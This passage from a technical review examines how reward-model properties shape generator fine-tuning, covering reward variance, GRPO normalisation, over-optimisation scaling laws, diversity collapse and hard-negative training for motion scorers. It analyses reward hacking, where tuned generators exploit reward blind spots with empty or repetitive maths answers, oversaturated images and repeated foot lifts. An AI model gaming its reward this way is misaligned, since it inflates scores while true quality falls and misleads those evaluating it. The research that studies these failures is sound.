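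Training with the inaccurate reward model is fast only if the generator already produces the good output fairly often. The upper limit on training time is roughly inversely proportional to that output's initial probability, so an output with probability 0.001 may take 100 times as long as one with probability 0.1.

The theorem establishes only that such reward models exist, not that accurate reward models tend to be flat. Razin and colleagues stress that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models work well and others badly. They still consider accuracy desirable because an inaccurate reward model is more likely to lower the true reward later in training.

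Best-of-N sampling does not have this problem. It keeps only the candidate with the highest score, so the gaps between scores make no difference. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy predicts performance much better for best-of-N sampling than for PPO.

A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the generator. Suppose there are two equally good generators and two good outputs, P and Q. The first generator often produces P and almost never Q, and the second does the opposite. One reward model gives a high score only to P, and the other only to Q. The first generator learns quickly with the P model but slowly with the Q model, because almost all the generator's outputs then get the same low score. The reverse is true for the second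 generator.

Low reward variance may also partly explain why some top-scoring reward models hardly helped in the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues.

### Experiments with language models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth in place of human judgments, so they could measure the "true" reward exactly.

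They trained five reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had ranked. For each model, the pairs came from the generator for a different share of prompts: 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward model by reducing the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table gives each reward model's properties before tuning, with all scores on the same scale.

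| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the generator's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% from the generator | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then tuned the generator with RLOO for six passes over the prompts, repeating each run three times. With flattened ArmoRM, the true reward rose much more slowly than with less accurate models. For the first couple of passes, tuning on one of the trained reward models even raised ArmoRM's score more than tuning on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, however, the true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may start to fall.

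After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. The average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the rise in the true reward, at 0.94. Accuracy on the generator's own outputs had a correlation of −0.28.

These correlations come from only six reward models, and the negative one depends heavily on the deliberately flattened model. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the generator's outputs rise together, so we cannot tell from those runs which of the two matters. The direct comparison between ArmoRM and its flattened version is stronger evidence for variance, because the two rank all outputs in the same order.

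In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues tuned several Pythia and Llama-3.2 generators with four public reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The reward model that gave the highest true reward depended on the generator. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score of the four (65.4, against 90.9 for the highest) but the highest reward variance with every generator. The reward it assigned also rose the most during training, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match.

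Multiplying all the scores by a large number increases their variance, but Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this did not change the results. When the original variance is low, sampling noise can dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplying the scores magnifies the noise along with the signal. The researchers suggest sampling more outputs per prompt to estimate the gradient better, or training the reward model to leave larger gaps between the scores of good and bad outputs.

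### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO already rescales scores. It subtracts the group's mean from each output's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get that output's advantage. If the four outputs in a group score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages, so the generator gets an equally strong push in both cases.

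If the scores are exact, dividing by their standard deviation largely removes the disadvantage of a flat reward model. In the earlier example with A, B and C, the spread-out model raises the probability of C 63 times as fast as the flat model without this division, and 1.4 times as fast with it. Because the flat model ranks the three correctly, it now raises the average true reward about 8 times as fast as the spread-out model when the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1.

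But a learned reward model's scores are not exact. If we hold the mean and standard deviation fixed, an error of 0.001 in one score changes that output's advantage by about 0.9 in the first group of four and by less than 0.005 in the second. Random errors average out over many samples, as they did in the coding experiments of Rad and colleagues, but consistent errors do not. If a reward model scores dark images 0.001 too high and the images in a group differ in little else, training pushes the generator strongly towards dark images.

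In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this effect, which they call an "illusory advantage", is why GRPO often goes wrong in image generation. When they tuned the image generator FLUX.1-dev on the reward model HPSv2, the score kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160 and the colours became heavily oversaturated. With another reward model, UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, which fits the explanation, but two reward models can differ in many other ways.

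In their derivation, the gradient is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, which holds only if the gaps between scores stay the same as the standard deviation shrinks. The gaps shrink with it, as in the two groups of four above, so GRPO's steps do not get larger. Closely spaced scores instead make the direction of each step depend on smaller differences, which are more likely to be errors.

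To address this, Wang and colleagues use a reward model that compares two images at a time. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons with the other images in its group that it wins. As a control, they also kept UnifiedReward and converted its scores into win rates, which changes only the spacing between rewards in a group, not the order of the images. The table shows results on their own 600-prompt benchmark, UniGenBench, and on the older GenEval.

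| Reward used for tuning | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| UnifiedReward win rate | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Pairwise model's win rate | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that switching to relative comparisons is the key to stabilising training. The images support this to some extent, because converting the scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift towards darkness. On the UniGenBench benchmark, however, the larger gain came from changing the reward model. Converting the scores added 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise reward model added another 5.1. The table has no error bars, so the 0.7 points could be chance.

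They also say that win rates help because they are more spread out than the original scores. But GRPO removes that extra spread when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 become win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which give the same advantages as the scores. Win rates change the advantages when the scores are unevenly spaced. If the scores are 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.720, the top image's advantage is 1.73 using scores and 1.34 using win rates. The generator therefore gains less by pushing one image's score far above the rest, which seems a better explanation of why the drift slowed.

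In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the pairwise verdicts at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This test did not cover consistent errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, lists how tuning amplifies a reward model's errors as one of the most important open problems.

### Rewards that pass a gradient to the generator

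The bound on training time applies to policy gradient but not to differentiable rewards, where the update uses the slope of the score. The slope can be steep even when the variance is tiny. Suppose a generator bends a figure's knee to about 30 degrees every time, with a standard deviation of 0.01 degrees, and the score rises by 0.5 per degree. The reward variance is only 0.000025, so plain policy gradient would learn slowly, but the slope of 0.5 is a clear signal to bend the knee further. Conversely, if a motion scores 1 when the knee bends past 30 degrees and 0 otherwise, and half the motions pass, the variance is 0.25, but the slope is zero almost everywhere and so can't guide the update.

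EasyTune uses a differentiable reward, so we cannot use the theorem to predict whether a motion scorer such as TMR will tune a generator slowly. We would have to measure the slope of its score at generated motions and check that following the slope improves them. Slopes that are too steep can also cause problems.

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about reward variance with this kind of tuning. They built reward models from vision-language models of 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each reward model compares a new image with a reference image for the same prompt, and the reward is the probability it assigns to "yes", meaning that the new image is better. They tuned two image generators, FLUX.1-dev and Seedream-3.0, and human evaluators judged how well the results matched the prompts. In the table, the first accuracy column uses held-out pairs from the reward models'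 training data, and the second uses pairs from public datasets.

| Reward model | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, public data | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Accuracy on a single dataset does not fully explain these results. The 4B model is 4 points less accurate than the 2B model on their own data, yet fine-tuning Seedream-3.0 with it gives a score 4.2 points higher. The 4B and 8B models have the same accuracy on public data, but the 8B model gives better results with both generators. The benefit of a larger reward model also depends on the generator. Going from the 8B to the 26B reward model adds 3.2 points for Seedream-3.0, 1.8 for a version about a fifth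 of its size, and 0.6 for FLUX.1-dev. The largest reward model is still best for all three, so the order does not reverse as it does in the third theorem.

Wu and colleagues also report that rewards from the larger reward models kept varying late in training, while those from the 1B and 2B models settled into a narrow range. They interpret a narrow range as a sign that the generator has started to produce uniform, high-scoring images, and a wide range as a sign that it is resisting this change.

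The theorem uses the variance before tuning begins, but the experiment measures it over a window of 1,000 training steps. The measured variance therefore mixes differences between prompts with changes in the generator, and late in training it is partly a result of the tuning. The larger reward models are also generally more accurate, so the experiment cannot show that higher variance made the images better.

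A comparison of scoring methods separates these factors a little better. Among 2B models, a conventional reward model that outputs a score directly gave lower variance during tuning than one that uses the probability of "yes". But when Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on image quality, using 8B models that score one image at a time, switching to the probability of "yes" raised the result only from 70.8 to 71.6 for FLUX.1-dev and from 80.7 to 81.0 for Seedream-3.0.

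## How a generator exploits a weak reward model, gradually or suddenly

A reward model whose scores vary enough to move the generator can still move it in the wrong direction. During tuning, the generator may learn to produce more and more outputs that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. Quality sometimes declines slowly over a long run, but a run that looked healthy can also fail within a few steps.

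### Four ways a run can fail

During over-optimisation, the learned score still rises while true quality falls. A training collapse is a sharp loss of performance from which the run does not recover. In a diversity collapse, the generator's outputs for a prompt become nearly identical, even while they score well. Learning stalls when the generator hardly changes, which is the risk with the flat reward models that Razin and colleagues studied.

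| Failure | Learned score | True quality | Variety of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls | Often shrinks |
| Training collapse | May fall as well | Drops within a few steps and stays low | Outputs often degenerate, for example into repetition |
| Diversity collapse | Rises or stays high | Each output may still be good | Shrinks |
| Stalled learning | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | Hardly changes |

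Of the learned score, output quality and output variety, tuning automatically measures only the learned score. That score can rise whether a run is succeeding, over-optimising or losing diversity. To tell these cases apart, developers need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings or known correct answers, and several outputs per prompt to measure variety.

The failures can also occur together. Once a generator finds one kind of image that the reward model overrates, it may produce little else. Papers use the word "collapse" loosely. For instance, Wang and colleagues reported a collapse in image quality with HPSv2, which was also over-optimisation because the score kept rising.

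### Gradual decline

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take many comparisons at every stage of tuning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as the preferred one. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then tuned a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on each proxy, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

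The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If we measure the generator's distance from its starting point by the square root of the KL divergence, the following curve fits the gain in gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast true quality rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the gains shrink as the generator moves away. The derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, and setting it to zero gives the peak:

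$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta\, d^*$$

The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks. Between those two distances, the generator is getting worse but is still better than before tuning.

Here is an example with made-up constants, where $\alpha$ is 1 for both reward models.

| KL divergence | $d$ | Gain with $\beta = 0.5$ | Gain with $\beta = 0.4$ |
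|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.78 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 | 1.35 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4. With $\beta = 0.4$, it peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20.1. A 20% lower $\beta$ therefore lets the generator reach 2.7 times the KL divergence before its quality starts to fall.

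In the experiments, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The $\beta = 0.5$ column therefore represents a smaller reward model, and the $\beta = 0.4$ column a larger one. The two columns start out the same, so a short trial run may not show that a reward model is weak.

The amount of preference data also mattered. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the average loss on held-out pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. (Guessing gives 0.693.) The size of the generator had less effect. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from tuning because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller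 generator's.

Random errors in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose the learned score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Outputs that score 2 points above average are, on average, 1 point above average in true quality. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but average true quality still rises with the score.

True quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the generator moves away from the outputs the reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the generator can keep lengthening its answers long after this stops helping. They expect such errors to account for most of $\beta$, and random errors to show up in $\alpha$. The experiments did not vary the two kinds of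 error separately, so this is an interpretation of the fitted curve.

Results on individual prompts are much less orderly than the average. Gao and colleagues give the example of one of their smaller proxies choosing among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, it picked a sponge (learned score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Out of 100, it picked a rambling answer about a tornado (learned score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Out of 30,000, it picked a pothole (learned score 0.95, gold score 0.55), which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

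The pothole example also shows a limit of the study. A sponge is the usual answer to the riddle, so the gold model has flaws of its own. Optimising for its judgement could move outputs away from what people want, and the experiment cannot measure that difference. Gao and colleagues also warn that the proxies and the gold model may share errors, which would make the proxies look more robust than they are.

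### Later tests of the curve

Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept one that fitted well. For best-of-N sampling they used a slightly different curve, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$. They chose it using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000 and confirmed that it held. They made no such advance prediction for reinforcement learning, where the formula also has an unrealistic infinite slope at $d = 0$.

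*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the test to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It measures true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the tuned model's answers. The reinforcement-learning curve fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fits about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The rise and fall in true quality therefore seems general, but the logarithm in the reinforcement-learning formula is less certain.

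Neither study provides a simple rule for how much tuning a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

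$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ applies however good the reward model is. A generator that starts out ignoring quality can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ by moving a distance $K$. This agrees with the early part of the curve, where gains are roughly proportional to $d$. The limit from $M$ depends on how many relevant responses the comparisons cover. They involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the data give no reason to prefer any response outside that relevant set. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average.

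With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 0.001, the data support a KL divergence of up to about 6.4 and a gain of at most $3.6\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons raise these limits to 8.7 and $4.2\sigma$. By this rule, more data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 prompts. The predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains and fit better than growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$.

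The experiments matter more than the proof. The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about similar responses, but reward models are useful because they generalise. However, the experiments applied the reward models through best-of-N and through policy tilting, which shifts probability towards a fixed generator's higher-scoring responses, so they do not show what happens in a long PPO run. The formula also levels off, while the curve of Gao and colleagues falls. The formula describes the largest gain that the data can support, so it suggests when to stop but does not predict how much damage follows if training continues.

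### Sudden failures under a process reward model

The smooth curves above are averages over many prompts and do not predict abrupt failures. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes several such failures in language models tuned on mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The paper's method is called PURE.

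This reward model did well on the usual tests. When it selected from 1,024 answers to each problem in the MATH benchmark, it chose a correct answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote and 42.4% for a single answer. It also set a new record for average score on ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds the first error in a solution.

When the process reward model was the only source of reward, tuning went well at first. At about step 270, however, over-optimisation set in suddenly, and the share of correct answers fell sharply while the learned reward rose. Cheng and colleagues trace this to answers such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without access to later steps, so it gives a harmless opening a high score even if no solution follows. The same problem appeared in every run that relied on the process reward model alone. The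 benchmark results do not reflect this collapse because they come from the best saved checkpoint, and they show the tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B improving from an average of 39.5 to 49.3.

Another run ended in training collapse. In that run, Cheng and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B with doubled process rewards and added a verifier that gave 1 point for a correct final answer. The verifier had reference answers for about a tenth of the problems.

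Until step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, which did no visible harm. At step 361, the verifier began judging some answers correct that were highly repetitive or reached the length limit of 8,192 tokens. By step 365, rewards and accuracy had both dropped sharply. Each step made one update to the generator, so the collapse took no more than five updates. Answers kept getting longer and more repetitive until about step 380.

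Cheng and colleagues attribute the repetition to training that rewarded it. A verifier that checks only the final answer will pass an endlessly repetitive response if the answer matches. The process reward model could have given such responses low scores, but its training data contained no examples of them. Once some repetitive responses earned high rewards, the generator produced more of them, which earned more rewards.

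This account is plausible, but it rests mainly on the order of events in a single run with unusually large process rewards. Cheng and colleagues tried giving repetitive answers 0 points instead of 1, but this did not help much, and they found that the model had switched to kinds of repetition their detector missed. The result would also fit a run already becoming unstable for another reason, with repetition as a symptom. The verifier could reward only about a tenth of the answers, while the doubled process rewards applied to all of them, so the reward model's blind spot may have mattered more than the verifier's.

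A third failure depended on how the algorithm used the scores. In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. PURE instead uses the lowest of those rewards, and gives no credit or blame to steps after the worst one. With the same reward model, training on sums collapsed at around training step 25, whether or not the verifier contributed to the reward. By training step 80, the average benchmark score was about 30, compared with 39.5 for the untuned model. Training on minimums stayed stable for over 200 training steps.

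In an invented example, a solution has two planning steps scored 0.9 and 0.8, followed by two wrong calculations scored −0.4 and −0.3. With sums, the credits are 1.0, 0.1, −0.7 and −0.3, so training makes the planning more likely and the calculations less likely, even though the solution is wrong. Repeated over many problems, this teaches the generator to plan and never calculate, which is the behaviour Cheng and colleagues observed. With minimums, the credits are −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 and 0, so training makes the first error and the steps before it less likely.

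The reward model's scores for the individual steps were reasonable in both cases. The same weakness in a reward model may therefore do little harm with one training rule and ruin the generator with another, so it is hard to say how good a reward model has to be without specifying the training method.

### Why outputs become alike

Diversity collapse doesn't require any error in the reward model. In an account of why fine-tuned image generators keep producing the same picture, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, start from the usual objective, the average reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$. The distribution that maximises it is

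$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best generator, by this objective, is the original one with every output reweighted by the exponential of its score.

Suppose the original generator produces two images equally often, and they score 0.80 and 0.82. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the second image becomes 1.2 times as likely as the first. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it becomes 7.4 times as likely, and with $\lambda = 0.001$, about 485 million times. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single image with the highest score. Mathematicians call this distribution a Dirac delta, which is where the paper's title comes from.

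Even a perfect reward model would have this effect, as long as one image scores higher than all the others. With a weak reward model, the choice of highest-scoring image may also be arbitrary. A score difference of 0.02 could easily be an error, but the generator would still stop producing the lower-scoring image.

The formula describes the end point of training, which real runs may never reach, so Liu and colleagues also consider what happens during training. The KL penalty acts only on images the generator produces, so once it stops producing a certain kind of image, nothing brings that kind back. Suppose a kind of image falls from 10% of outputs to 0.01%. Such images become 1,000 times rarer, but the penalty term for each one grows only with the logarithm of this drop, to about 6.9 times $\lambda$. If training draws 16 images per prompt, only about one group in 600 will contain such an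 image.

Liu and colleagues converted images into feature vectors and found that the area these covered shrank steadily during GRPO tuning. When tuned with PickScore, a reward model of human preferences, two versions of Stable Diffusion produced similar subjects and compositions from different random starting points. Their method, DRIFT, avoids some of this narrowing. Among other things, it rewards images for differing from the rest of their group, and it gave 4% to 81% more diversity at the same level of reward, depending on the comparison.

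Diversity collapse is hard to rule out because it has the same cause as successful tuning. The reward pushes the generator towards high-scoring outputs, and one way to raise the average score is to concentrate on fewer of them. By contrast, experiments by Gao and colleagues suggest that a better reward model should at least delay over-optimisation.

### Reward hacking in generated motion

Tan and colleagues show two examples of what can happen when tuning continues after the motion generator has converged. One prompt describes a person who stands up, lifts the right foot and puts it down again, but an over-tuned generator makes the figure lift its foot repeatedly. Another describes a person who squats, then stands up and moves forward, but the generated figure moves forward while still squatting.

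They describe such motions as matching the text but physically unrealistic. That fits the first example better than the second, where the motion also gets the order of events wrong. The reward may favor such motions because it compares one vector for the whole motion with one vector for the whole text. Such a score may reflect that a foot lift or a squat occurs, but not how often or in what order. If so, extra foot lifts could raise the similarity to a caption that mentions only one.

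Elsewhere in the same paper, Tan and colleagues call their method "free from reward hacking". The two statements are compatible if this one covers only the checkpoint they selected, since they recommend stopping soon after convergence. But they base the claim on a "quantitative analysis" and cite a figure that shows sample motions, which cannot establish how often hacking occurs.

After tuning, MLD scores higher on R-Precision than real recordings do (0.581 against 0.511). This alone is not a sign of reward hacking, because MLD++, a stronger generator, already scores 0.548 before any reward-guided tuning. But above the level of real motions, a higher R-Precision is not evidence of greater realism. Tuning raises MLD++'s R-Precision to 0.591 but barely changes its FID, from 0.073 to 0.069.

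Human ratings are more informative. Tan and colleagues had five participants rate motions generated by the original and tuned versions of MLD and MDM for the first 100 prompts of the HumanML3D test set. They report that the tuned versions consistently did better. Together with the large improvement in MLD's FID, this is good evidence that tuning made the motions better overall.

The study is weaker evidence against over-optimisation because it compares the tuned generator with the untuned one, and a generator well past its peak can still be better than the untuned one. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.5$, a generator at a KL divergence of 36 has lost more than half of its peak gain but is still better than at the start. The study's description also suggests that the tuned generator was trained with a KL penalty, while the main results come from tuning without one. If so, the participants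 did not rate the version most likely to have exploited the reward.

People could locate the peak by comparing several checkpoints from the same run. Suitable checkpoints would be easy to choose, because Tan and colleagues report how long each method takes to reach a given reward. EasyTune reaches 0.75 in 358 seconds, compared with 2,617 for DRaFT, an earlier differentiable-reward method. It is also the only method to reach 0.80 and 0.85 in the time allowed. Tan and colleagues rightly treat these results as a sign of stronger optimisation, but stronger optimisation also brings the generator sooner to the point where the score and true quality diverge. Human ratings of motions at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 would show whether quality was still improving.

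Tan and colleagues also tested whether their reward model can distinguish real motions from generated ones. When they replaced the caption with an empty text, the model scored the real motion higher in 48 of 50 cases. This suggests that the reward partly reflects realism, which could discourage the worst distortions. But the generated motions came from MLD before tuning. A reward model that detects an untuned generator's flaws may still miss new ones that tuning introduces, as the repeated foot lifts suggest.

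Tan and colleagues report less about variety. When they tune MLD, the standard Diversity metric for motion goes from 9.724 to 9.465, slightly closer to the 9.503 of real data. But this metric compares motions made for different prompts, whereas a diversity collapse narrows the range of motions for each prompt. A generator that always produced the same kick for "a man kicks" could still have a normal Diversity score.

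## Sharpening a reward model with hard negatives

Over-optimisation begins with outputs that the reward model overrates, so one remedy is to train the reward model on examples it currently gets wrong. Tan and colleagues do this for motion with self-refinement preference learning (SPL), the first of EasyTune's two stages.

### Why human comparisons are scarce

An annotator comparing two motions has to watch both clips and notice small differences in timing, order or balance. Tan and colleagues say large, high-quality sets of comparisons are hard to collect because this work is expensive and such nuances are difficult to capture.

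Some human comparisons of motions do exist, such as MotionPercept, which Tan and colleagues use to train a preference score in *MotionRFT*. The score agrees with the human choice on 86.09% of test pairs. But because it takes only a motion as input, without a caption, it can learn which motions look better but not whether a motion matches its caption.

SPL uses captioned recordings to build comparisons that involve the text. For each caption, the matching recording is the preferred motion and some other recording is the rejected one. If the true motion scores 3.0 and a randomly chosen rejected motion scores −2.0, the Bradley-Terry loss is only 0.007, so the pair barely changes the scorer. A hard negative, a non-matching example that the scorer rates highly, produces a much larger update.

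### SPL step by step

For each caption $c$ and its recorded motion, SPL works as follows:

1. Score every motion in the retrieval pool against the caption. In the main experiments, the pool is a random batch of 32 motions.
2. Keep the K motions with the highest scores. The main experiments use K = 10.
3. If the true motion is not among them, the retrieval has failed. Make the true motion the preferred one, $x^w$, and the highest-scored motion in the pool the rejected one, $x^l$.
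4. Convert the two scores into probabilities and update the encoders to make the true motion more probable.

The last step uses a softmax and a KL divergence:

$$P(x^w) = \frac{e^{R(x^w,c)}}{e^{R(x^w,c)}+e^{R(x^l,c)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SPL}} = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = -\log P(x^w)$$

The target $Q$ gives the true motion probability 1 and the wrong one probability 0. This divergence is separate from the KL penalty on the generator. With this target, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss, so the new part of SPL is where the pairs come from. The scores change after every update, so later searches can find different mistakes.

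Suppose the true motion scores 2.0 and the best wrong one scores 3.0. The true motion then has a probability of $1/(1+e) = 0.27$, and the loss is 1.31. The gradient with respect to each score has magnitude 0.73, and the update raises the true motion's score and lowers the wrong one's. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.31 and the gradient magnitude 0.27.

Since each score is a scaled product of two vectors, the update moves the true motion's vector towards the caption's vector and the wrong motion's vector away from it. The caption's vector also moves towards the true motion's vector and away from the wrong one's.

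InfoNCE, the contrastive loss used to train retrieval models, already gives hard negatives more weight, but it spreads the correction over the whole batch. If the other 30 motions in the example all score 0, the caption-to-motion part of InfoNCE pushes down the highest-scoring wrong motion with a strength of 0.35 and splits another 0.52 among those 30. SPL applies its full 0.73 to a single motion, which is efficient if that motion really is wrong but harmful if it actually matches the caption.

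SPL also ignores moderate mistakes. With K = 10, a true motion ranked tenth counts as a success even though nine wrong ones score higher.

### What happens after a successful retrieval

EasyTune gives conflicting accounts of this case. In the main text, Tan and colleagues set both motions in the pair to the true one and skip the update. Their formulas agree with this, since the target and the predicted probability are both 0.5 for each motion, which makes the loss and the gradient zero. But in their appendix on the choice of K, the model trains on its original objective after a success. Another appendix includes both versions. Tan and colleagues may mean that training skips only the preference loss, but the algorithm they print contains no other loss.

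The reported ratio in the main setup is about one failure for every 20 successes, so the two versions train the scorer very differently. One trains it only on its mistakes, while the other continues the training that first made it good on about 95% of captions.

The difference matters for stability because a scorer can lower its loss on mistakes without learning to rank anything better. If it gives every motion the same vector (embedding collapse), the true and wrong motions score equally, and the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.69. Halving the trainable scale factor $\tau$ also lowers the loss, to 0.97, by turning the scores of 2.0 and 3.0 into 1.0 and 1.5, but the ranking stays the same.

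Both shortcuts lower the loss on every pair that SPL mines, because the wrong motion always starts with the higher score. Ranking the pair correctly would lower the loss further, so collapse isn't inevitable. But training only on failures doesn't directly penalize the scorer for getting worse on the other captions. The original InfoNCE objective does. If all 32 motions in a batch have the same vector, the loss is $\log 32 = 3.47$, compared with 0.51 for a scorer that gives the true match a probability of 60%.

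Researchers in face recognition met this problem long before SPL. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network on triplets, each with two photos of one person and a photo of someone else. Their loss asks for the squared distance to the other person's photo to exceed the squared distance to the same person's photo by a margin of 0.2:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; d_{\text{same}}^2 - d_{\text{other}}^2 + 0.2\big)$$

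They warned that always choosing the hardest negatives can produce a collapsed model early in training. This can happen because giving every photo the same vector can lower the loss. For example, if a photo's squared distance is 0.6 to a photo of the same person and 0.4 to a photo of someone else, collapsing cuts the loss from 0.4 to 0.2.

FaceNet avoids collapse by using semi-hard negatives, which are farther away than the matching photo but still within the margin. With a squared distance of 0.7 to the other person, the loss is 0.1, and a collapse would raise it to 0.2. SPL instead uses negatives that score higher than the true match. However, it starts from a trained retrieval model, while FaceNet's warning is about networks early in training.

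### Results with a strong retrieval model

Tan and colleagues applied SPL to ReAlign, their strongest starting model. The table shows recall on HumanML3D, in batches of 32, for finding a motion from a caption and the reverse.

| Measure | Text-to-motion, before | After SPL | Motion-to-text, before | After SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R@1 | 67.59% | 69.31% | 68.94% | 70.23% |
| R@3 | 87.44% | 88.66% | 87.95% | 88.72% |
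| R@10 | 96.28% | 96.75% | 96.28% | 97.04% |

Every figure improves slightly. Text-to-motion R@1 rises by 1.72 points, or about 75 of the roughly 4,380 test motions. SPL removes about 5% of the text-to-motion errors at R@1 and 13% at R@10. For motion-to-text, it removes 4% and 20%. The proportionally larger reduction in the worst mistakes, those counted at R@10, is what one would expect, because SPL trains on a caption only when the true motion falls outside the top ten.

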